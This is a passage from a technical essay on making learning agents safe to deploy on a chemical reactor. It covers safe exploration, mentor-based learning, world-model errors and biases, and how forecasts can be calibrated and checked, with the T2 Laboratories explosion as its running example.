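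*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) reports that this approach has worked safely and with little data on real systems, but is hard to extend beyond policies with a few adjustable numbers. One example of such a policy is the PID controller, a standard industrial device with three main settings. This limitation matters less for a plant than for a walking robot. If the agent may tune only the three settings of an existing coolant controller, the owner loses some performance but gets a guarantee that is much easier to support.

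The owner must still show that the risk changes smoothly, but a runaway is a sudden change. Below some critical flow, the peak temperature jumps by hundreds of degrees, and a figure of 4°C per litre would be badly wrong. The owner could defend the figure within a range that the laboratory has tested, and set the limit well inside that range. But T2's test records might have looked smooth too, because the tests stopped just short of the second reaction.

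### A safe policy to start from

The agent can also start from a cautious policy that already works, if the owner has one. It can then depart from that policy a little at a time and return to it when in doubt.

ActSafe, a learning algorithm, starts with a set of policies known to be safe and learns a world model that also estimates the uncertainty due to what it has not yet learned. The agent picks the safe policy whose predicted results are most uncertain. The resulting data reduce the uncertainty, and more policies then pass a worst-case test and join the set. In two simulated balancing tasks, the agent incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration, whereas a version that relied on the model's average forecast did. In harder tasks with camera images, ActSafe sharply reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

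Those camera tasks also began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps during which violations did not count. If the reactor agent acted every five minutes in eight-hour batches, the same warm-up would take about 2,100 batches, or 13 years at T2's busiest pace. The owner could not allow violations during that time, so the data would have to come from a simulator or from the plant's existing logs.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor called SOOPER. Before each action, the agent adds the safety penalty it has already incurred to a pessimistic forecast of the penalty that would follow if it took the action and then handed control to the cautious policy. If the total is below the safety limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this keeps the expected penalty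 within the limit in every episode, while regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. A simulator supplied the cautious policy. The agent then roughly doubled its reward by learning on the real car, and it met the safety constraint throughout all five training runs. This is among the best evidence that a physical machine can learn safely, but five runs without a violation cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a 45% chance of a violation in the next. The constraint also limits the average penalty for unsafe behaviour, so a car could meet it and still hit an occasional tyre. They leave it to future work to limit the probability of reaching particular states and to learn without resets.

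The reactor's present cooling procedure could serve as the cautious policy, and the owner can use the plant's records to show how safe it is. But those records have to be long. T2's, for example, supported an upper bound no lower than 1 in 44. The agent may also hand control back to this procedure too late, because a coolant flow that prevents a runaway in a normal batch may not stop one that has begun. SOOPER allows for this by using a world model to forecast from the reactor's current state, so its guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

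Other experiments reduced failures but did not eliminate them. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push fragile objects, avoid a moving obstacle and kick a ball. A world model predicted the next few steps, and a separate recovery policy took over when the model predicted a failure that would need human help. Over 50 training episodes per task, this reduced such failures by an average of 73.1%. In simulation, failures still occurred in 879 to 3,393 episodes per million steps, depending on the task. *CAPSULE* (2026), which trains its model on existing data before the agent starts to explore, also reports far fewer violations on simulated walking and hopping robots, though some remained.

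If the reactor agent's early runaways fell by the same 73.1%, the expected number in its first 100 batches would drop from 0.19 to 0.05, still five times an allowance of 0.01. The robot's training would also be hard to copy, because Li and colleagues had people steer the arm into failures so that the world model could learn to recognise them. Nobody can do that with a full-size reactor.

Results from one machine may not carry over to the next either. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 100 training runs on three kinds of real robot and reports that some widely used default settings can be harmful.

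### A mentor to ask

A mentor is a person or trusted controller whom the agent can ask what to do. The mentor's answer gives the agent information about an action it has not tried.

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues examined whether an agent with a mentor can ever stop asking for help. In their model, each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these probabilities. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. Total regret must approach zero as T grows, because an average over the steps could hide a catastrophe. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never sees the probabilities, just as an operator can see whether a vessel burst but not how likely it was to burst.

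In general, safe learning is provably impossible for an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps. In the worst case, its regret approaches 1 and it almost surely causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

The proof divides the possible situations into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest, it guesses and is wrong half the time. The expected number of catastrophes is about 11, and the agent's chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 77,000.

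The agent can escape this result if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that it can learn. It must know a class of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn from examples when no catastrophe is possible. (Formally, it needs a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and situations that are not too concentrated on a few cases. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns a class can fit.)

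The agent gives each candidate policy a weight. At random moments it asks the mentor what to do, then lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently from the mentor. At other times it picks a candidate according to the weights and checks how close the current situation is to an earlier one where the mentor chose the action that candidate would take. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor. The weights make wrong actions rare, and the distance check limits the harm each one can do. Both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks fall to zero as T grows.

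The distance check relies on an assumption called local generalisation, which is that advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. In symbols,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

where μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation s, m(s) is the mentor's action there, and L is a constant. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the two spots would not really be similar, and a good description of them would have to place them far apart. For the reactor, a description based on temperature alone would fail wherever a second reaction begins.

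The 2025 work extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets anything. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start. Regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than roughly

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment with high stakes and no resets.

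The guarantee becomes very weak as n grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)), so halving it requires T to grow by a factor of 2^(2n+2). With one dimension that factor is 16. With four, such as temperature, pressure, elapsed time and coolant temperature, it is about 1,000, and with ten it is about 4 million. The agent must have asked questions in or near almost every kind of situation, and the number of kinds multiplies with each added reading. These are upper limits, and a real agent might need fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that data collected beforehand could improve the bounds considerably, which is one argument for pre-training.

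Access to a mentor is probably the easiest of these assumptions for a plant to satisfy, because the plant already has operators who run the reactor. Showing that those operators are safe enough and can answer in time is harder.

### When the mentor is wrong or late

The theorems guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, however good or bad the mentor is. Suppose the operators cause a runaway in 1 of every 1,000 batches. Their chance of completing 10,000 batches without one is about 1 in 22,000, so even an agent that is certain to cause a runaway has a regret of less than 0.00005 and satisfies the guarantee, although it is useless to the owner. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use AI if none exists.

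In their model, the mentor also answers before the agent acts. At T2, the explosion came ten minutes after the operator reported a cooling problem. An operator who is away from the screen or needs to check a valve first could use up most of that time. The agent therefore needs a safe action to take while it waits, such as opening the coolant valve fully, and the owner has to show that this action works when the coolant supply is failing. If twenty plants share one expert, a contaminated shipment of raw material could also make all twenty agents ask for help at the same time.

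### Situations that only look familiar

An agent that fails to notice an unfamiliar situation won't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure the distance between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has built such a detector. They also assume that the agent observes everything relevant.

Practical detectors rely on signs of uncertainty. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses several critics, networks that each estimate how well the policy will do, and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the situation is new. But critics trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way. Better adaptation can make the problem worse. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026)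 presents a method for adapting to tasks outside the training range, but cautions that a policy that adapts more confidently can also fail more confidently. It advises treating the method's guarantees as local and adding safeguards during operation.

Any of these detectors can fail if a relevant measurement is missing. T2's 42nd batch was a third larger than earlier ones, but its starting temperature and pressure could have looked the same. An agent that received only those readings would have classified the batch as familiar and had no reason to ask. Its critics, working from the same readings, would have had no reason to disagree.

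## Building a model that predicts consequences

The learning algorithms ActSafe and SOOPER both use a world model's forecasts to decide which actions to allow, so their safety depends on how engineers build the model and what data it learns from.

### From a history to a forecast

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, describe a world model as an encoder followed by a predictor. The encoder compresses everything the agent has observed and done so far, hₜ, into an internal state:

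zₜ = e(hₜ)

The predictor takes this state and a proposed action, aₜ, and assigns probabilities to the possible results:

p(zₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ, cₜ, dₜ | zₜ, aₜ)

Here zₜ₊₁ is the next internal state, oₜ₊₁ the next observation, rₜ the reward and cₜ the safety cost. The variable dₜ marks an event that ends the forecast, such as a burst vessel.

The encoder needs the history because no sensor in the reactor directly measures how much raw material is left to react. A mixture at 120°C may have most of it left or almost none. The model has to estimate the amount from how long the batch has been running and how much heat the coolant has carried away.

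Suppose the mixture is steady at 120°C, the limit for this recipe is 140°C, and the agent acts every five minutes. It is considering a cut of one tenth in the coolant flow. In a simplified reactor, the cut adds 1°C at every step, and each degree above 120°C adds another 0.2°C at the next step because a hotter mixture reacts faster. If x is the number of degrees above 120°C, then

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + 1

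A one-step forecast, which covers five minutes, gives 121°C, so the cut looks harmless. A ten-step forecast uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, which gives 121, 122.2, 123.6, 125.4°C and so on. The temperature passes the limit at the ninth step, after 45 minutes, and reaches 146°C at the tenth. An agent that used only the one-step forecast would have approved the cut.

A real forecast would also be uncertain. The model can sample thousands of possible futures for the same action, and the share that end in a runaway is the estimated risk.

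### Kinds of world model

Engineers can write a model of the reactor without any machine learning, starting from its energy balance:

C × dT/dt = Q − UA × (T − T_coolant)

C is the heat needed to warm the contents by one degree, Q is the heat the reaction gives off per minute, and UA measures how easily heat passes through the wall into the jacket. Mineral scale lowers UA. A larger batch raises Q, usually without a matching increase in wall area. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may come with stated assumptions under which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises. A digital twin is a model of one particular machine, updated from that machine's sensors, so it could lower its value of UA as scale builds up.

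Learned models differ in what they represent, so they can miss different hazards. The last four rows of the table follow Wang and colleagues' comparison.

| Kind of model | What it predicts | Safety information it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based simulator or digital twin | Temperature, pressure and other quantities, from equations | Reactions and faults its designers left out |
| Compact latent model | Changes in a short numerical summary of the situation | Hazards missing from the summary, which an assessor may be unable to see |
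| Value-only model | The reward to expect, and what a planner needs to maximise it | Anything that has not affected the reward |
| Video generator | Future camera images | Causes that do not show in the image, such as pressure or force |
| Object or occupancy model | Where objects will be, or which parts of a space will be full | Rare or hidden objects, and less obvious alternative futures |

Dreamer, a well-known latent model, lets an agent practise inside its compact summary of the environment, which takes much less computation than generating images. MuZero predicts rewards, values and promising moves without reconstructing what it observes. This is efficient, but if a reactor model were trained only to predict yield, nothing in its training would lead it to track a relief valve that has stuck shut, because the valve has no effect on yield in a normal batch. Some newer systems use one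 network both to propose actions and to predict their results. Wang and colleagues warn that both functions can then fail together, making the prediction a poor check on the action.

Engineers can also combine physics with learning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes three ways. Training can penalise forecasts that break a physical law, which discourages violations but does not rule them out. The network's structure can enforce the law exactly, but if the law is wrong or incomplete, the forecasts will be wrong too. A physics simulator can model the part of the system that engineers understand while a network learns the rest.

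The combination of simulator and network suits the reactor best, because the energy balance is well established and the effect of scale on the jacket is hard to calculate. This combination would not have been enough at T2 Laboratories unless someone had included the second reaction in Q.

### Errors that grow with the forecast

Suppose a learned model of the simplified reactor uses a factor of 1.1 instead of 1.2. Its first forecast is exactly right, and its second is 122.1°C instead of 122.2°C, an error that a plant thermometer could easily miss. The model would pass almost any test of its five-minute forecasts, but by the tenth step it predicts 136°C when the true figure is 146°C, and it never predicts that the temperature will cross the limit.

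This is called compounding error. If each step adds an error of at most ε, and the system multiplies any existing error by at most L, the error after H steps is at most

ε × (Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of this form and credits it to a 2018 paper by Asadi and colleagues. With an ε of 0.5°C and ten steps, the error is at most 2.2°C if L is 0.8, but 13°C if L is 1.2. If L is 1, the errors add up to at most 5°C.

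Better training can reduce ε, but L depends mostly on the reactor. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) compared the effects of the system, the data and the training method, using both simulated and real-world data, and found that the system's own dynamics had the strongest influence on how large the errors became. A well-cooled reactor drifts back to its steady temperature, so small errors fade. Close to a runaway, extra heat produces more heat, so errors grow and long forecasts are least accurate when the owner most needs them.

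The agent can limit the damage by forecasting again from new readings every five minutes. But this helps only if there is still time to act when the readings first differ from the forecast, and T2's operator had ten minutes.

An error's size is also a poor guide to how much it matters. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the error shared by all candidate actions from errors in the predicted differences between them. The shared error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the differences gave a better ranking of the actions than correcting only the shared error. A safety case has to consider both kinds of error, because a reactor model that predicts 10°C too low for every coolant setting would rank the settings perfectly but could still approve some that let the temperature exceed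 the limit.

### When the logs mislead

A model trained on plant logs can mistake a correlation for an effect, as in the earlier example of operators who open the coolant valve when the vessel runs hot. An unrecorded difference between batches can cause the same mistake.

Imagine that half of all batches use a reactive shipment of raw material and half a mild one. The operators recognise reactive shipments by experience, but they do not record them. They use a high coolant flow for 90% of the reactive batches and 10% of the mild ones. These are the average peak temperatures:

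| | High flow | Low flow |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive batches | 150°C | 170°C |
| Mild batches | 125°C | 130°C |
| All batches in the log | 147.5°C | 134°C |
| All batches, if the agent always chose this flow | 137.5°C | 150°C |

More coolant lowers the temperature in both kinds of batch. But across the whole log, high flow is associated with peak temperatures 13.5°C higher, because the operators used it mainly on the hotter batches. A model trained only on flow and temperature would predict that cutting the coolant cools the reactor. Its forecasts would be accurate while the operators kept setting the flow, but would fail once an agent acted on them. The model has learned P(Y | A), the distribution of outcomes when people happened to take action A, but the agent needs P(Y | do(A)), the distribution when A is set regardless of the circumstances.

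Recording the missing variable solves this problem only if the operators sometimes varied their response. If they always used high flow on reactive shipments, the log would contain no information about what low flow does to one. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a log holds only one action for each situation, then for every model that uses the action, another ignores it and fits the log equally well. Training may still produce a model that responds correctly to the action, by drawing on similar situations, but a good fit to the log is no evidence that it has.

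The most direct remedy is to deliberately vary the action within known safe limits and record the results. An owner who cannot do that has to rely on assumptions about causes, such as the energy balance.

After a near miss, the owner may want to know what would have happened in that same batch if the operator had opened the valve five minutes later. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes the standard method, which is to infer the batch's hidden conditions from what happened, change only the action, and predict again. Different causal models can fit all the records and still give different answers. When no one can check the assumptions behind a single answer, the roadmap recommends giving a range.

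### Realistic pictures of the wrong event

Many of the newest world models generate video, because video is the most plentiful record of the physical world. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a video generator as a world model only if it predicts how the future changes with the robot's action.

Current models often fail to predict what happens when an action goes wrong. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five pre-trained models the movements of a robot hand, including many grasps that were off-centre or badly timed. They compared the models' predictions of how the object would move with a baseline that copied the first frame, as if nothing moved. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline. An automated check found no obvious visual fault in 99.67% of the best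 model's videos, but the object often stayed near its starting place when it should have tipped or slid.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to training data that consists mostly of successful demonstrations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in six existing models, all of which predicted failed runs less accurately than successful ones.

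Rewarding a model for physical plausibility is not enough either. When Tu and colleagues trained a model on altered actions with that reward alone, it tended to produce nearly motionless scenes, or believable motion that did not match the action. Their full method also rewards the model for following the action. This method needs no footage of the failures the model is supposed to predict, which helps when those failures are dangerous to film. But a plausibility check can only reject events that it classifies as impossible, and T2's staff would have found it entirely plausible for a reactor to remain stable above 390°F.

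### The safest-looking action

Even a model with no overall tendency to underestimate risk becomes optimistic once a planner searches its forecasts. Suppose the agent compares 100 cooling schedules, each with a true runaway risk of 1%. The model's estimate for each is off by a random factor:

estimated risk = 1% × eᶻ

where Z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two thirds of the estimates lie between 0.37% and 2.7%, and their average is 1.65%, which is higher than the true risk. But the planner picks the lowest. The lowest of 100 draws of Z is typically about −2.5, so the chosen schedule appears to carry a risk of

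1% × e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.08%

This is about a twelfth of its true risk. A wider search makes the error larger:

| Schedules compared | Apparent risk of the one chosen | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.008% | 1% |

With a million candidate schedules, the planner would typically find one that seems to meet the owner's target of 1 in 10,000, even though all of them were a hundred times too dangerous. Searching that many takes little computation.

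Even if a model's estimates are unbiased for every candidate plan, it overestimates the value of the plan that looks best. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, traces this general result to Smith and Winkler (2006), who called it the optimizer's curse. The chosen plans also tend to be ones the training data do not cover, because the model's errors are largest there.

For example, a planner might choose among 99 of these unfamiliar schedules and one familiar schedule, whose true risk is 0.1% and which the model predicts exactly because it has been used for so long. There is a 65% chance that at least one unfamiliar schedule appears safer, in which case the planner would choose a schedule ten times as dangerous as the familiar one.

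The calculation assumes the errors are independent. Similar schedules usually share errors, so a million small variations on one schedule amount to far fewer than a million independent draws. The effect also varies between planners. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured how far each plan's predicted reward exceeded the reward the agent then received. Every planner tested overestimated the reward, and did so more over longer forecasts, but part of this came from how the researchers had trained the model to estimate value. They found no evidence that their combination of mathematical optimisation and random sampling exploited the model's errors more than sampling alone.

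In the reactor example, a more accurate model helps more than a narrower search. Halving the standard deviation of the noise raises the apparent risk of the chosen schedule from 0.08% to 0.29%, while halving the number of schedules raises it only to 0.11%. The owner can also have the planner add a margin for the model's uncertainty. The model's risk estimate for the recommended action should not go into the safety case uncorrected, because the search chose that action for its low estimated risk.

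### Collecting failures without causing harm

To predict runaways, the model needs examples of batches going wrong and of operators bringing them back under control. *Kairos* (2026), a report by the developers of a robot world model, argues that a short recording of a failure, a recovery or a borderline case may be worth more than hours of ordinary success.

Plant logs are the easiest source of training data to obtain. Most of their batches are uneventful, but near misses show how the reactor behaves close to its limits. A model would have learned more about the danger from the three early T2 batches that heated up unexpectedly than from dozens of routine ones. Each record must include the action the plant actually carried out. Suppose the agent proposes cutting the coolant, but a safety filter opens the valve fully instead. If the log pairs the agent's proposal with the safe result, a model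 trained on it will learn that cutting the coolant is safe. Wang and colleagues call such a record intervention-contaminated.

Engineers can cause as many failures as they like in simulation. Zhao and colleagues started from successful grasps, then shifted the hand, rotated it or changed when it closed, producing about 62,000 simulated runs. They trained one model further on a selection of these runs, about half of them failures, and added extra training signals from the simulator. Its error in predicting object motion fell by 28.2%, and by 35.0% for objects that were not in that training. Before the training, the model predicted the difference between two actions' results less accurately than a baseline that assumed no difference. Afterwards, its error on this measure was 43.3% lower. However, the same method increased another model's error in predicting object motion by about a fifth.

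Their experiments also show why the training data should include successes. Adding failed grasps improved predictions of how objects move when a grasp fails, but a model trained only on successful grasps was the most accurate for objects the robot held securely. A reactor model likewise needs data from ordinary batches to learn how reactions remain stable.

A simulator can only reproduce the physics that someone put into it. Engineers can discover what it leaves out by causing real failures on equipment built to withstand them. Chemists, for example, deliberately trigger runaway reactions in calorimeters, which are small, strong vessels that measure the heat of a reaction. The calorimeter must be well insulated, because a recipe that stays cool in an ordinary small flask can run away in a full-size reactor. A reactor ten times as wide as the flask holds a thousand times as much but has only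 a hundred times the wall area, so each litre loses heat about a tenth as easily. An insulated test that continued past 390°F should have revealed T2's second reaction.

### A test of training on failures

Xu and colleagues tested whether failure data could repair already released world models. They took successful robot demonstrations, left the actions unchanged up to a chosen moment, and then introduced an error, such as a weak grip or an early release, at several levels of severity. Because the altered actions could still succeed, they ran each one in simulation or on a real robot arm and recorded the result. They then trained the models further on both the failures and the successes.

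Before the repair, the model rated 80% of failing actions as likely to succeed in simulated tasks like those used for this training. After the repair, it did so for between 30% and 43% of them in four separate training runs. In the run with the lowest figure, the model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 74% of the time, up from 50%, which is no better than guessing. When the real arm had to pick up and place a cup, a model trained only on successes produced success-like forecasts for 27 of 30 failing attempts. Including failures in the training data reduced this to 10 of 30.

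Most of this improvement seems to come from comparing different actions in the same situation. Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 of their altered demonstrations and another on 140 failures that a robot had produced on its own. Both models also trained on the same successful examples. The gap between the average scores for successful and failing actions was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the robot's own failures. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so comparing actions in the same situation may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

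The repair also made the model wrongly rate more successful actions as failures (38%, up from 31%). On a harder set of tasks with no failure data of its own, the model rated only 2.5% of failing actions as successes, but it also rated 99% of successful actions as failures. An owner who checks only whether the model recognises failures could therefore approve one that predicts failure for almost every action.

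Better forecasts did not reliably produce better control either. In another simulated kitchen, brief training on failed grasps cut a robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, though longer training brought it back to 26. The network being trained also chose the robot's actions, so it may have copied some of the failures. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) reports a similar effect on a pushing task, where adding 8,000 failed runs lowered the success rate of a policy that imitates its data from 15.1% to 13.6%, but raised that of a policy trained inside a world model from 20.5% to 22.5%. For the reactor, it is safer to train the world model on accidents but keep them out of any data that the agent imitates.

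The remaining errors are far too common for a safety case. If the repaired model rated 30% of dangerous coolant settings as safe, a planner searching for high yield could cause an accident by finding just one of them. All these results also come from robots handling household objects, where researchers could list the likely mistakes in advance and act them out. T2's chemist could not have done that for a reaction nobody at the company knew about.

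## Testing whether the predictions can be trusted

Before the reactor's owner relies on a world model's forecasts, someone has to check how often they come true. The check must use real batches that engineers kept out of the model's training, because a model can accurately predict the batches it learned from and still be wrong about the next one.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Suppose the model forecasts, at the start of each batch, the probability that the temperature will cross the recipe's 140°C limit. Engineers set aside 1,000 batches and take one forecast from each, because several forecasts for the same batch would share one outcome. They group the forecasts by stated probability and count the crossings:

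| Stated probability | Batches | Average forecast | Crossings | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 800 | 1% | 16 | 2% |
| 5% to 20% | 150 | 10% | 27 | 18% |
| Over 20% | 50 | 40% | 30 | 60% |

The model understates the risk in every group. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between forecast and frequency, with each group weighted by its share of the batches:

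ECE = 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.03

The maximum calibration error is the largest single gap, here 0.20.

The engineers can then recalibrate the model. The simplest way is to replace each forecast with the observed frequency in its group, so that 10% becomes 18%. Isotonic regression, a common alternative, fits a curve that never falls as the raw forecast rises. Either correction will look good on the batches used to fit it, so the engineers must test it on new batches, then on batches made under different conditions, such as with another supplier's raw material. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025), a study of vehicles that steer by camera, used four separate datasets: one to train the predictor, one to fit the recalibration, one to bound the remaining error and one for the final test.

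A calibrated forecast can still be useless. In the example, 73 of the 1,000 batches crossed the limit, so a model that forecast 7.3% for every batch would have an ECE of zero without telling the operators which batches to watch. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem. It is a score on which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the true probability, and it also rewards forecasts that separate risky batches from safe ones. The best known is the Brier score, the average of (q − y)², where q is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

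(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when q equals p. The second is due to chance, and even a perfect forecast cannot reduce it.

The constant forecast of 7.3% has a Brier score of 0.068. The original model scores about 0.053 despite its poor calibration, and about 0.050 after recalibration. An owner should ask for both the ECE and the Brier score, because one can improve while the other gets worse. Mao and colleagues recalibrated one of their predictors and cut its ECE from 0.102 to 0.016, but its Brier score rose from 0.013 to 0.024.

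### Why an error of 0.01 says nothing about 1 in 10,000

A low ECE does not show that an agent meets the owner's risk target. If a model forecasts zero risk of a runaway for every batch when the true risk is 1 in 100, its ECE is only 0.01, but the agent causes a hundred times as many runaways as the owner allows. A model that forecasts a 1.01% risk for an agent whose true risk is 1 in 10,000 has the same ECE, even though that agent meets the target.

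A model can have a very low expected calibration error (ECE) and still miss serious accidents. Suppose it predicts the risk of a runaway reaction correctly for all but 20 of 10,000 batches, and gives those 20 a risk near zero when the true chance is 50%. The mistake adds only 0.001 to the ECE, but about ten of those batches will run away.

The Brier score is also insensitive to rare events. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 and the model predicts 1 in 10,000, its expected score is less than 0.1% worse than that of a perfect forecast. The logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule known in machine learning as cross-entropy, is 18% worse because it heavily penalises a model when an event occurs that it had assigned a very low probability. The logarithmic score is better for comparing forecasts of rare harm, but the test data must still contain enough runaways for the difference to show.

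Checking directly that a stated risk of 1 in 10,000 is not too low takes about 30,000 batches without a runaway, as many as testing the agent itself. The owner can get further by testing forecasts of a more common event that comes before a runaway. Suppose every runaway must first cross 140°C and then overcome an emergency cooling system. If crossings happen in at most 1 batch in 50, and the cooling system fails in at most 1 crossing in 200, the risk of a runaway is at most

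1/50 × 1/200 = 1/10,000

Four crossings in 500 batches give a 95% upper bound of 1.8%, just under 1 in 50. About 600 successful trials of the cooling system would support the other figure. Together, the two 95% bounds give at least 90% confidence in the result. But the owner must also show that no runaway can occur without registering on the thermometer, and that the cooling trials were as demanding as a real emergency.

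### Conformal prediction

Engineers can also use held-out batches to put a margin around each forecast. Suppose they record how far the peak temperature was from the forecast in each of 99 batches, sort these errors by size, and find that the 95th smallest is 6°C. Conformal prediction then guarantees at least a 95% chance that the next batch's peak will be within 6°C of its forecast. The next batch's error brings the total to 100 and is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This works for any model, although a poor one will have a wide margin.

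The guarantee assumes that the batches are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. This assumption can easily fail in a reactor. For example, if half the shipments are reactive, with a 13% chance of crossing the limit, and half are mild, with a 1% chance, a model that cannot tell them apart and always forecasts 7% is calibrated. If the supplier then sends only the reactive kind, crossings nearly double, but the forecasts stay at 7%. Scale in the cooling jacket and updates to the agent also make later batches differ from earlier ones.

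The agent's planning also breaks exchangeability. A planner tends to choose actions whose risk the model has underestimated, so the errors measured on the operators' actions will be smaller than the errors on the agent's. The calibration data should therefore include actions that the planner chose.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all batches, so the margin could hold for 99% of ordinary batches but only 59% of unusual ones, if those make up a tenth of the total. A margin that fails at most once in 10,000 batches would need at least 9,999 held-out batches, or 64 years of production at T2's busiest pace.

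Mao and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the chance of staying safe. Their predictors used recent camera images to estimate the probability that a vehicle would be safe some number of frames later. Safe meant staying on the track for a simulated racing car, keeping a pole within 6° of upright for a simulated cart, and staying in its lane for a small real car. Some predictors estimated the probability directly from the images, while others used a world model to forecast what would come next and a separate evaluator to judge whether the forecast was safe.

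Recalibration worked much better in simulation than on the real car. For the longest forecasts, it brought the ECE below 0.02 in 13 of 16 combinations of predictor and simulated task. On the real car, the eight predictors' ECEs remained between 0.03 and 0.24. The researchers then computed conformal bounds on the gap between the average forecast and the share of safe outcomes in a group of similar forecasts. The bounds averaged 0.04 for the cart, 0.06 for the real car and 0.09 for the racing car, and they held in at least 96% of tests on average. So if a group of forecasts for the real car averaged a 1% risk, the actual rate of unsafe outcomes in that group could be about 7%. Bounds this wide are useful for deciding when to slow down, but they are far too coarse to show that a risk is below 1 in 10,000.

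The evaluators were also unreliable on unfamiliar images. The racing car evaluator mistook an unsafe situation for a safe one 0.4% of the time on ordinary images and 53% of the time on distorted images produced by the world model. The researchers reduced the 53% rate to 7% by adjusting the evaluator as it ran until it gave consistent and confident answers for altered copies of the same image. This method needs no new safety labels, but an evaluator's consistent answers can still be wrong. Mao and colleagues limit their approach to systems whose safety can be judged from the sensor data, which would exclude a reactor whose relief valve is stuck shut while its pressure reading is normal.

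### Estimating what the model has not learned

A forecast of 10% can mean that one batch in ten crosses the limit by chance, or that there is too little data to determine whether the batch is dangerous. More data can reduce the second kind of uncertainty, which is called model uncertainty.

The usual way to estimate model uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a set of models that differ in their random starting weights or training data, and see how much they disagree. Suppose five models all forecast 10%. The average is the same if four forecast 0% and one forecasts 50%, but now the disagreement shows that at least some of them have not learned how this batch behaves. The variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

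total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between models

When the models agree, all 0.09 of the uncertainty comes from chance. When they disagree, 0.05 comes from chance and 0.04 from what the models have not learned. An owner could have the agent ask for help whenever the second part is large, although models trained on the same data can still make the same mistake.

Ensembles are expensive for video models, which often have billions of weights. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, instead trained one video model together with a probe, a smaller network that reads the video model's internal signals and estimates how accurate its prediction is. They call the method C3. The video model receives a starting image and a robot's planned movements, then generates the future in a compressed form. Each small part of this compressed video counts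 as accurate if

|predicted value − true value| ≤ ε

The threshold ε sets how strict the test is, and the probe gives the probability that the prediction passes for each part of the video. Mei and colleagues trained the probe with proper scoring rules, and two of these, the Brier score and cross-entropy, gave nearly the same calibration. One version of the probe used a fixed threshold, another sorted errors into ranges, and a third let the user choose the threshold when running the model. A colour map marks uncertain areas of the video in red. In one example, the video model generated a green object in the robot's gripper that did not exist, and the probe marked it as uncertain.

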